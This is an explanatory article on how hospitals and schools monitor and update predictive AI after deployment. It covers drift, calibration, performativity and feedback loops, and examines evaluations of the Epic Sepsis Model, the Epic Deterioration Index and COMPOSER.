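# Monitoring and updating AI systems after deployment in hospitals and schools

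## What monitoring after deployment involves

Post-deployment monitoring is the set of checks that an organisation makes on an artificial intelligence (AI) system after it starts using it. The organisation (the hospital, clinic, school or authority) is the deployer, and the company or agency that built the system is the vendor. Hospitals and schools use AI to estimate what staff cannot yet see about people, and to do some of the judging and explaining that staff lack time for. A hospital may use software that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or marks suspicious areas on an X-ray. A school may use software that estimates each pupil's chance of dropping out, grades essays, or acts as a tutor by answering questions in a chat window.

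Vendors of medical devices are legally required to track them once they are on sale, which is called post-market surveillance. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for British hospitals (2026), distinguishes this from a hospital's own monitoring and asks departments to check that suppliers are doing it. Vendors and hospitals each have information that the other lacks. A vendor may not know that a hospital has bought a new scanner, and a single hospital may see too few rare errors to spot a pattern. Hospitals also cannot assume that a vendor has a surveillance plan. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a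 plan for surveillance after deployment. Medical-device law does not cover software that predicts dropout or grades essays, so a school may have to rely on its own checks.

### Why a test before launch is not enough

A test before launch compares a system's predictions with known outcomes for one set of people at one time. After launch, hospitals and schools use the system on different people, and conditions may change. Drift is a change over time in the system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to outcomes, that can make it less accurate. *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)*, from the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, gives an example of each. If the local population ages, the inputs no longer resemble the data the developer trained the system on (data drift). If a new variant of Covid-19 brings different symptoms, a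 tool that diagnoses the disease from symptoms becomes less accurate even though its patients are the same sort of people as before (concept drift). In schools, data drift can occur when a district takes in pupils from a closed neighbouring school, and concept drift can occur when a state changes its graduation rules, which changes what a given attendance record implies.

The software changes too. The Royal College describes an update to a tool that measures nodules on chest scans. When staff ran the old and new versions on the same scans, the number of nodules differed in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up.

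Staff habits are harder to test in advance because people adjust to a tool once they have it. In an illustrative case from the same guidance, an emergency department uses AI to move abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A radiographer notices a bleed on a child's scan but does not mention it, assuming the AI will prioritise the scan. The tool was not intended for children, and the report comes hours late.

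How often systems degrade is less clear than the warnings suggest. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites work by Vela and colleagues, who found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields. It cautions against reading that figure as the share of medical tools that will degrade. But in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) trained a model on Scottish health records up to May 2014 and found no statistically significant loss of performance when they tested it at five later dates, the last in May 2017. All of those dates fall before the Covid-19 pandemic, and the researchers say its effects still need checking.

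### What the numbers mean

Suppose a hospital runs a system on 1,000 patients to predict who will develop a certain condition, and 100 of them do. (The same table would serve for 1,000 pupils, 100 of whom fail to graduate.)

| | Developed the condition | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The label is the true outcome for each person, against which the hospital judges the prediction. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here 60 of 150, or 40%. Sensitivity matters most to the patients the system misses, while positive predictive value matters to the nurse who answers the alerts. When positive predictive value is low, staff get into the habit of ignoring alerts, which is called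 alert fatigue.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. At a hospital where only 50 in 1,000 patients develop it, the same system might still catch 60% of cases and wrongly flag 10% of everyone else. It would then flag 30 true cases and 95 other people, so its positive predictive value would drop from 40% to 24% with no change in the software.

Both figures depend on the score at which the system raises a flag, but the AUC (area under the curve) does not. The AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one true case and one other patient, in which the true case has the higher score. The 100 true cases and 900 other patients form 90,000 pairs, so if the true case scores higher in 72,000 of them, the AUC is 0.8. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

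Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among the 150 flagged patients, 60 cases occurred. An average predicted risk of 40% would match that count, while an average of 60% would imply 90 cases and overstate the risk by half. The AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years, in which the ranking of patients held steady while calibration worsened. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* gives a starker example, a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on the following six years. The average daily error in predicted beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42,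 but a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have thought the model was improving, because the AUC rose slightly, from 0.860 to a mean of 0.875. Some of the increase in error is the usual gap between training data and new data, but most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022.

Dolin and colleagues stress that averages can also hide declining performance in a subgroup. If 50 of the 1,000 patients are children, the system can fail badly for them while the overall figures barely change.

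### From measurement to action

Monitoring is a loop in which the deployer measures the system, compares the result with a limit set in advance, looks for the cause of any breach, acts, and then measures again.

The Royal College puts an inventory first, because monitoring depends on knowing which systems are running and in which version. It then sorts what to monitor into people (whether staff use the tool as intended), process (whether the tool handles every relevant image promptly) and product (whether it is accurate). Stanford Health Care, a Californian hospital system, has its own three-part framework. The best way to check accuracy is to compare the tool's output with a pathology result or the patient's final outcome. If neither is available, the radiologist's report is the fallback.

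Some monitoring can begin in shadow mode, where a hospital runs the system on live data without showing staff the output. For a tool that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays, the Royal College suggests using this period to count the cases that the radiologist missed and the AI flagged, with an expert confirming them, and repeating the audit once the tool is live. Because nobody acts on the predictions in shadow mode, the hospital can measure their accuracy without staff reactions affecting the results, but it can't learn how staff will behave once they see them.

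The next step is to set a limit on how far performance may fall. Dolin and colleagues frame this as a statistical test. Let M₀ be the system's performance at launch, M₁ its performance now, and τ the largest drop that clinicians would tolerate. The alarm should sound only when the data are strong enough to reject the claim that M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ. This takes a lot of data. Suppose sensitivity was 60% over 100 true cases at launch and is 52% over the next 100. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the 8-point drop could easily be due to chance. If one patient in ten is a true case, the hospital needed another 1,000 patients to collect the second 100 cases.

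A control chart makes this comparison continuously. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a chart that plots a running statistic beside a control limit and raises an alarm when the statistic first crosses the limit. The hospital sets the limit so that chance alone seldom triggers an alarm. A simpler trigger is a rise in the rate at which the AI and radiologists disagree. In the Royal College's example, their disagreement rate for pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% over two audit cycles. This could prompt a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring until someone finds the reason.

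Finding the reason matters because different causes need different remedies. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as an option to consider after the investigation. If a records upgrade has stopped half the laboratory results from reaching the software, for example, the remedy is to reconnect the feed, whereas retraining would adapt the model to the missing data.

The mildest remedy is to recalibrate, which corrects the risk figures and leaves the ranking alone. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review of tools for diabetic kidney disease, recommends starting there, with an update to the model's intercept and slope. In symbols:

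new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

where the log-odds of a risk p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The intercept a shifts every risk up or down, and the slope b spreads the risks out or pulls them together. If that does not suffice, the vendor can retrain the model on newer data, which may change the ranking as well. Redesign alters what staff see or how the tool fits into their work. A deployer can also restrict the system to the patients or tasks for which it works, or withdraw it. In the Royal College's case of the child with the bleed, the department kept the tool for adults and changed the reporting list so that every child's head scan went straight to the top.

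After a fix, the deployer has to check the system again, because the fix can break something else. Guan and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting, in which a model updated on new data gets worse at things it used to handle, such as rare conditions. *High Time for Pathology AI* therefore recommends a rollback plan with every update. More frequent retraining doesn't guarantee better performance. In the bed-prediction simulation, retraining every six months raised the mean AUC to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave 0.892.

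### Why the measurements are hard to trust

All of this monitoring depends on knowing what happened to people and what part the system played in it, and the deployer often cannot determine either one.

The outcomes needed to check a system's predictions arrive long after the predictions are made. SPARRA, the Scottish score that Liley and colleagues worked on, estimates the risk of an emergency admission in the next 12 months, and Public Health Scotland recalculates it every month. By the time one month's scores can be fully judged, general practitioners (GPs) have received about a dozen newer sets. The delay is longer in schools. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts whether middle-school pupils will finish high school on time. Schools receive its colour-coded list twice a year, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable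 dropout algorithm* (2023), but the outcome for a twelve-year-old isn't known until about six years later.

Deployers fill the gap with proxy measures, quick measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters. A school can look at attendance or course grades. For hospitals, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging system's output. The extracted diagnoses can also be wrong, so the hospital has to check the language model too. If AI reports normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved, there is no human reading to compare with its report. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of these X-rays.

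Outcomes are also confounded, meaning that some third factor influences both the use of the system and the result. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that institutions often introduce predictive tools alongside other reforms. They mention a sepsis warning system for which before-and-after comparisons indicated lower mortality. If a hospital trains its nurses to recognise sepsis in the same year that it switches on the alerts, such a comparison attributes the benefits of the training to the software. The same problem arises in education, where a university that buys risk scores may also hire more advisers to act on them. Random assignment deals with this problem. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising protocol raised graduation by 7 percentage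 points. The trial is strong evidence for the protocol, but it tested the data and the advising together, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the predictions.

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts because people act on it, a problem called performativity. Feng and colleagues take the example of a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital. Clinicians book early follow-up appointments for the patients it flags, and some of those patients stay well as a result. Using the numbers from the table above, suppose 60 of 150 flagged patients would have been readmitted, but follow-up prevents 20 of those readmissions. The observed positive predictive value falls from 40% to 27%, so the model looks worse because clinicians used it to prevent readmissions. Similarly, a pupil flagged as likely to fail mathematics who gets extra help and passes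 is counted as a false alarm. There will be real pupils like him, since *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early-warning systems can reduce course failure and chronic absence.

The distortion can also make a harmful model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy only to the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours don't get the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner, as predicted, and the model's AUC stays high.

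To get around this, a deployer would need a comparison group whose predictions staff never see. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* notes that ethical, regulatory or clinical considerations can restrict such groups. A doctor might understandably refuse to hide a warning that she believes.

### Two meanings of "feedback loop"

"Feedback loop" can mean two different things, and SPARRA has both. One is design feedback, which is information from use that leads the makers to change the system. Any deployer should want more of this kind. Liley and colleagues, for example, intend to use GPs' comments to improve the model and how it presents its results.

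The other is performativity, in which a model's predictions change the data that people later use to judge or retrain a model. GPs have had access to version 3 of SPARRA since 2012–13, and the researchers trained version 4 on records from 2013 to 2018. Suppose a pattern of prescriptions used to lead to emergency admissions. Version 3 gave patients with that pattern high scores, their GPs monitored them closely, and many stayed out of hospital. The pattern would then look harmless in version 4's training data. If version 4 simply replaced version 3, those patients' scores would fall, their GPs might shift their attention to other patients, and the admissions could return.

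Contamination can instead raise a model's rate of false positives. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) cites work showing that this happens when people rely too heavily on the model's predictions and it is retrained on data it has influenced.

For SPARRA, Liley and colleagues propose showing GPs the higher of the two scores, so that no patient's predicted risk drops just because earlier care worked. This slightly worsens AUC and calibration, and it means version 3, whose coefficients date from 2012, has to keep running.

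## The Epic Sepsis Model: what hospitals found when they checked it

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model with little independent testing. When outside researchers tested it, the results depended heavily on how they defined sepsis and on whether they counted scores that came after doctors had begun treatment. Doctors' decisions had also complicated the work on SPARRA, whose researchers had to allow for the way GPs' earlier decisions had shaped their data.

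### How the model works and how it spread

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the US. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. The early signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure, also occur in many other illnesses. Tom Valley, an intensive-care doctor, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) that clinicians still miss many patients with sepsis.

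Epic Systems sells the software in which many US hospitals keep their patients' records. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which computes a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 or 20 minutes, using inputs from the patient's record such as age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures. The first version was a penalised logistic regression. It multiplied each input by a fixed weight and added up the results, and the penalty kept the weights small during training so that the model would not fit quirks of the training data. When a patient's score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software can alert a nurse or doctor.

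Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model came with Epic's record software, so hospitals using that software did not have to connect a separate product. Hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Outsiders could not easily validate Epic's model for them because it was proprietary. Epic maintained that its customers had "complete transparency", the journalist Kat Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

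### The Michigan validation

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a retrospective test of the model on 38,455 adult stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. To decide who had sepsis, they used the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a second definition that required a diagnosis code, two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction.

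Wong, Otles and colleagues found sepsis in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random scores. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the 2,552 cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. Scaled down to a hospital with 1,000 patients, the results look like this:

| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
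| Flagged | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| Not flagged | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff who checked all 181 flagged patients would find sepsis in about one in eight, and they would still have to find 44 other cases on their own. Doctors were already treating many of the 22 flagged patients who had sepsis. In the whole sample, the researchers found 183 flagged patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. That is about 5 in every 1,000 stays, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

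The results came from the first version of the model at one academic hospital, and other hospitals got different results. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pools three studies with a combined sample of 922,754 and finds an AUC of 0.65, compared with Epic's own range of 0.76 to 0.83. The index of heterogeneity is 99.7%, meaning that nearly all the variation between the results reflects real differences between sites or methods rather than chance. The pooled AUC is therefore a poor guide to how the model would perform at a particular hospital.

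Some hospitals switched the alerts off, and doctors at others learned to ignore them, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*.

### Why Epic's own figures were higher

Epic had evaluated its model using a different definition of sepsis. It identified patients with sepsis from hospital billing codes and set the time of onset by when clinicians acted. A Michigan researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but that billing codes alone are an imprecise definition and not the one that matters to patients.

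Billing codes make the task easier because they mostly record the sepsis that doctors recognised. If nobody recognises a patient's sepsis, the bill may omit it, and the model then isn't penalised for missing that patient. Dutta and colleagues cite a study at another hospital that judged the first version by diagnosis codes and reported an AUC of 0.83. The patients there were also different, so the choice of label can't explain the whole gap between 0.83 and 0.63.

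Dutta and colleagues isolated the effect of the label by keeping the patients and the scores the same. They ran the model's second version, which Epic released in 2022, in shadow mode on 198,494 patient encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston. They then compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis:

- Sepsis-3, which researchers use most, found 5,832 cases, and the AUC was 0.89.
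- SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting, found 2,366 cases, and the AUC was 0.94.
- The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, designed for surveillance, found 3,881 cases, and the AUC was 0.85.

A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures. The highest AUC also doesn't mean the most useful alerts. At thresholds that balanced missed cases against false alarms, positive predictive value was 11.4% under Sepsis-3 and 6.8% under SEP-1, which counts fewer patients as cases.

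Timing had an even larger effect. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics at 12.30. The order enters the record, the patient's score passes 6 at 12.45 and triggers an alert, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 2 pm. A standard evaluation counts the alert as a success because it came more than an hour before the official onset, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

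Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the first version's accuracy came from alerts like this. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020. For each stay, they took the highest score before a cut-off, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps doctors judge how ill a patient is), if that came before the patient met the criteria.

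| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of those orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of the orders came before the patient met the criteria, so for most patients the last row best shows how well the model would warn a doctor. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, told the University of Michigan that the model's data probably reflect clinicians' suspicions.

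Reliance on doctors' decisions doesn't account for the whole drop. The record contains less information early in a stay, so any model will do worse then. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Reliance on doctors' decisions may explain the difference of about 0.06 between the two drops. The orders are also an imperfect sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, because the first order in nearly half of the cases was a lactate test, which a doctor can request for other reasons.

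### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 results. In a statement that Jercich quotes, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible. Epic said a higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms and suit ordinary nurses and doctors better. It also pointed to the 183 patients, whom the model might have helped staff to catch.

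The argument about the threshold is only partly convincing. Kamran and colleagues note that Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would cut false alarms, but it can't catch more cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them. It also wouldn't change the AUC of 0.63. The 183 patients are a better argument. Checking 38 flagged patients to treat one earlier may be worthwhile if each check takes a nurse two minutes, but it probably isn't if each alert leads to blood tests and unnecessary antibiotics.

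After the 2024 paper, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published evidence of better patient outcomes, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. An AUC cannot test that claim because it doesn't measure what happens when staff respond to alerts. A model with a mediocre AUC could still help patients if its alerts bring staff to the bedside sooner.

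### What changed when Covid-19 arrived

The pandemic changed the mix of patients on the wards within weeks, and the number of alerts rose. Severe Covid-19 causes fever, fast breathing and failing organs, which are among the signs a sepsis model uses. Kamran and colleagues cite work showing a large difference in alerts between patients with and without Covid-19, although the model ranked patients about equally well within each group. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have seen little wrong while its nurses dealt with the extra alerts.

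At the University of Pennsylvania Health System, a different model got worse without producing extra alerts. It estimates cancer patients' chances of dying and prompts oncologists to talk to those at high risk about their treatment and end-of-life wishes. KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money, turns out to require...* reports that the model became seven percentage points worse at predicting who would die during the pandemic. Ravi Parikh, the study's lead author, said the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation, and some of those patients may have had unnecessary chemotherapy.

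Both models kept producing scores on schedule, without a failure that would trigger an error message. Staff who saw more sepsis alerts could reasonably attribute them to a hospital full of very sick people. An oncologist who gets no prompt has nothing to notice, and the error shows up only when someone compares old predictions with later deaths. Penn found the problem during a routine check, but Parikh told KFF Health News that many institutions do not routinely monitor their tools. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, said that no standard existed for how to monitor them.

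The two failures required different checks. A control chart of alerts per 100 patients needs no labels, so it could have shown the change in the sepsis model within days or weeks. Detecting Penn's problem required regularly comparing predictions with deaths, which takes longer and costs more.

Finding out whether another product would do better is also expensive. Published AUCs are a poor guide because they come from different patients and different labels, so a hospital has to run the products on its own data. Yale Medicine did this with six early-warning systems, which alert staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate rapidly. The computation took several days on a supercomputer and showed huge differences in performance, according to KFF Health News. Its description of the work involved came from Dana Edelson, a University of Chicago doctor who co-founded the company behind one of the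 six systems. Few hospitals could repeat the comparison, and the system that did best at Yale might not do best elsewhere.

### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out, the company said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). It replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees, each correcting errors made by earlier ones. It also adopted the Sepsis-3 definition, under which a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection and a standard score of organ dysfunction rises by at least two points. In practice, researchers infer that suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics.

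The third change was local training. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, from company documents, that Epic began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before clinical use. Mass General Brigham, for example, trained it on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. Medicines are still among the inputs Dutta and colleagues list, so doctors' decisions can still influence the score.

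The largest published test covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained the model locally. Wong, Currey and colleagues set the threshold at each site so the model caught 60% of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

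The first version ran silently on the same patients, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better at every site. The comparison may slightly overstate the new version's advantage, because staff saw only its alerts. When a doctor responds to an alert by ordering cultures and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to count as a Sepsis-3 case. The researchers found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

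Copying another hospital's threshold is risky. If Michigan had used Emory's setting of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer. The model's scores are also unreliable at the start of a stay, until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within the first hour without a blood count, and the researchers had to leave them out of the analysis.

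The new version also appears to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also reported no significant loss when they cut off the scores before treatment, but their check is weaker than it sounds. Their version of Sepsis-3 already counts sepsis as starting at the first culture or antibiotic, so a cut-off at those orders removes very little. When they used the first lactate test as the cut-off instead, the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75.

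Sepsis-3 may also set the onset too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At Emory, the median correct alert came 1.9 hours before that onset. Eight cases are too few for a precise figure, but an alert that comes before the Sepsis-3 onset can still come after a doctor would have started treatment.

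False alarms remain common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, tested the second version, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. With the usual method, which takes one score per stay, the AUC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. When the researchers went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a given score, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figures are closer to what nurses experience, since they must decide how to respond to each alert without knowing how the stay will end.

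Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this to reduce the alert burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered a false alert early on, and the mute then suppressed the correct one. Hospitals that mute alerts should therefore check which ones are being suppressed.

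None of these studies compares the model with and without local training on the same patients, so it isn't clear how much the training helps. The evidence on drift is also limited. Dutta and colleagues tracked the model's accuracy week by week and detected no decline, but they followed it for less than six months. The four-site study did not measure whether patients were more likely to survive.

Many hospitals have yet to switch to the second version. Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that 95 organisations, with a total of 731 hospitals, were using it in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

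## Hospital alerts that change the outcomes they predict

Most tests of the Epic Sepsis Model measured how well its scores matched diagnoses of sepsis. Hospitals have reported patient outcomes for two other alert systems, the Epic Deterioration Index and COMPOSER. One network that uses the index reported fewer cardiac arrests, and the death rate among sepsis patients fell at the hospitals that introduced COMPOSER. Other changes at the hospitals could explain part of both improvements. If the alerts saved lives, they also made the models harder to monitor, because a patient whom staff treat in time looks like a false alarm in the records.

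### Cardiac arrests and the Deterioration Index

The Epic Deterioration Index uses vital signs and laboratory results to score each inpatient from 0 to 100, with higher scores for less stable patients. St. Luke's, a hospital network in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, uses it at all 16 of its campuses. When a patient's score passes 60, an alert goes to a remote centre where a nurse watches screens covering every patient.

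The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke's Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests* gives the network's own figures for 2022 to 2024. Cardiac arrests fell by 34%, emergency transfers to intensive care fell by 12%, and survival after cardiac arrest rose from 24% to 36%. If the figures for arrests and survival are right, deaths after cardiac arrest fell by about 44%.

These figures have no comparison group, so the alerts may not account for all of the improvement. Cardiac arrests may already have been falling as treatments improved (a secular trend), and 2022 began with a large wave of Covid-19. Any staff training that came with the alerts could also have helped. The figures also combine the effects of the score and the remote nurse.

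Alerts may also change which patients get high scores, which matters if a hospital counts deaths only among those patients. If nurses start checking vital signs more often, more patients will cross the threshold, including some who are only briefly unwell. Suppose 200 of 1,000 high-risk patients die, and closer checking adds 250 patients to the group, all of whom survive. The death rate drops from 20% to 16%, although the same number of people have died. A hospital can test for this by tracking deaths among all its inpatients, since the score doesn't affect who is in that group.

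### COMPOSER in San Diego

COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. It computes a new score every hour at two emergency departments of the University of California San Diego. When a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose score is above the threshold, an alert appears with the main reasons for the score, and the nurse records whether she will notify a doctor. If a patient's data are unlike the training data, the software marks the case as indeterminate, which reduces false alarms.

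Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 23 months before the alerts went live in December 2022 with 1,152 from the five months after. They also built a statistical forecast of what would have happened without the alerts, accounting for earlier trends, the season, the number of patients, their age and severity of illness, and Covid-19 infections.

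| | Before | Forecast without alerts | Observed with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Transfer to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The main result is that the death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than forecast (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 lives. The rate itself fell by only 0.8 points, with a standard error of about 1 point, so the fall could easily be chance. The remaining 1.1 points come from the forecast, which predicted a rise. A rise is plausible, because the alerts ran from December to April and sepsis patients do worse in winter. But the forecast was based on fewer than two full winters, both during the pandemic.

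The definition of sepsis depended on what doctors did, since a patient counted as a case only after a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. The alerts could therefore have changed the case mix, although age, severity scores and lactate levels barely differed between the two periods. Cases rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, or about 110 additional patients over the five months. If the alerts led doctors to treat 110 mildly ill people who all survived, excluding them would bring the death rate back up to 10.5%. But winter could explain the additional cases just as well, and the four-day rule excludes patients whose doctors soon stopped the antibiotics, so the real effect may be small.

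Training is harder to rule out as an explanation. The hospital surveyed its nurses, held educational sessions and gave staff frequent feedback. Boussina and colleagues report that no other quality-improvement programme ran at the same time, but that doesn't separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of the training that came with them. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

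The changes in treatment also look small beside the estimated benefit. At most 21 more patients received timely antibiotics, about as many as the estimated 22 lives saved, and prompt antibiotics do not save everyone who gets them. Although more patients also received fluids on time, and some may have got their antibiotics sooner within the permitted window, the estimate of 1.9 points may still be too high.

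Boussina and colleagues describe how the model was maintained in more detail than most evaluations do. Before launch, doctors reviewed its output in a silent trial, and the team adjusted the algorithm in response. After launch, a dashboard compared the median of every input with control limits taken from the training data. The team checked sensitivity and positive predictive value biweekly and had written a plan in advance to retrain the model if either fell below a set threshold. Neither had done so by the time of the report.

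The dashboard can catch a broken laboratory feed or a change in the patient population. Its accuracy checks are harder to interpret because staff act on the alerts. If they treat a patient early enough to prevent organ damage, the patient doesn't count as a sepsis case, which lowers the model's positive predictive value. If an alert leads staff to order cultures and antibiotics, a borderline patient can be counted as a case, which raises that value. Measured accuracy could therefore fall below the retraining threshold when the model is sound, or stay above it when the model is failing.

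### What a randomised or stepped rollout would add

In a stepped rollout, hospitals switch on the alerts at different dates in a random order. Halfway through, about half of them have alerts and the rest are still waiting, so a mild winter or a better treatment affects both groups. If death rates fall by 4.5 percentage points at the hospitals with alerts and by 3 at those without, the alerts account for 1.5 points of the drop. If every hospital trains its staff at the start, the comparison also separates the software's effect from the training's. A network the size of St. Luke's has enough hospitals for this design, but San Diego had only two emergency departments.

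Randomising individual patients gives a cleaner comparison, because the same staff treat both groups in the same week. But nurses who have learned from the alerts may watch all their patients more closely, which would make the alerts look less useful than they are.

Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, argue that conventional trials are a poor fit for this software. A trial usually takes a year or more, and by the end the hospital may be using a different model. They prefer trials that can adapt to updates along the way. Their objection is weaker for a model like COMPOSER, which had not needed retraining when its results came out.

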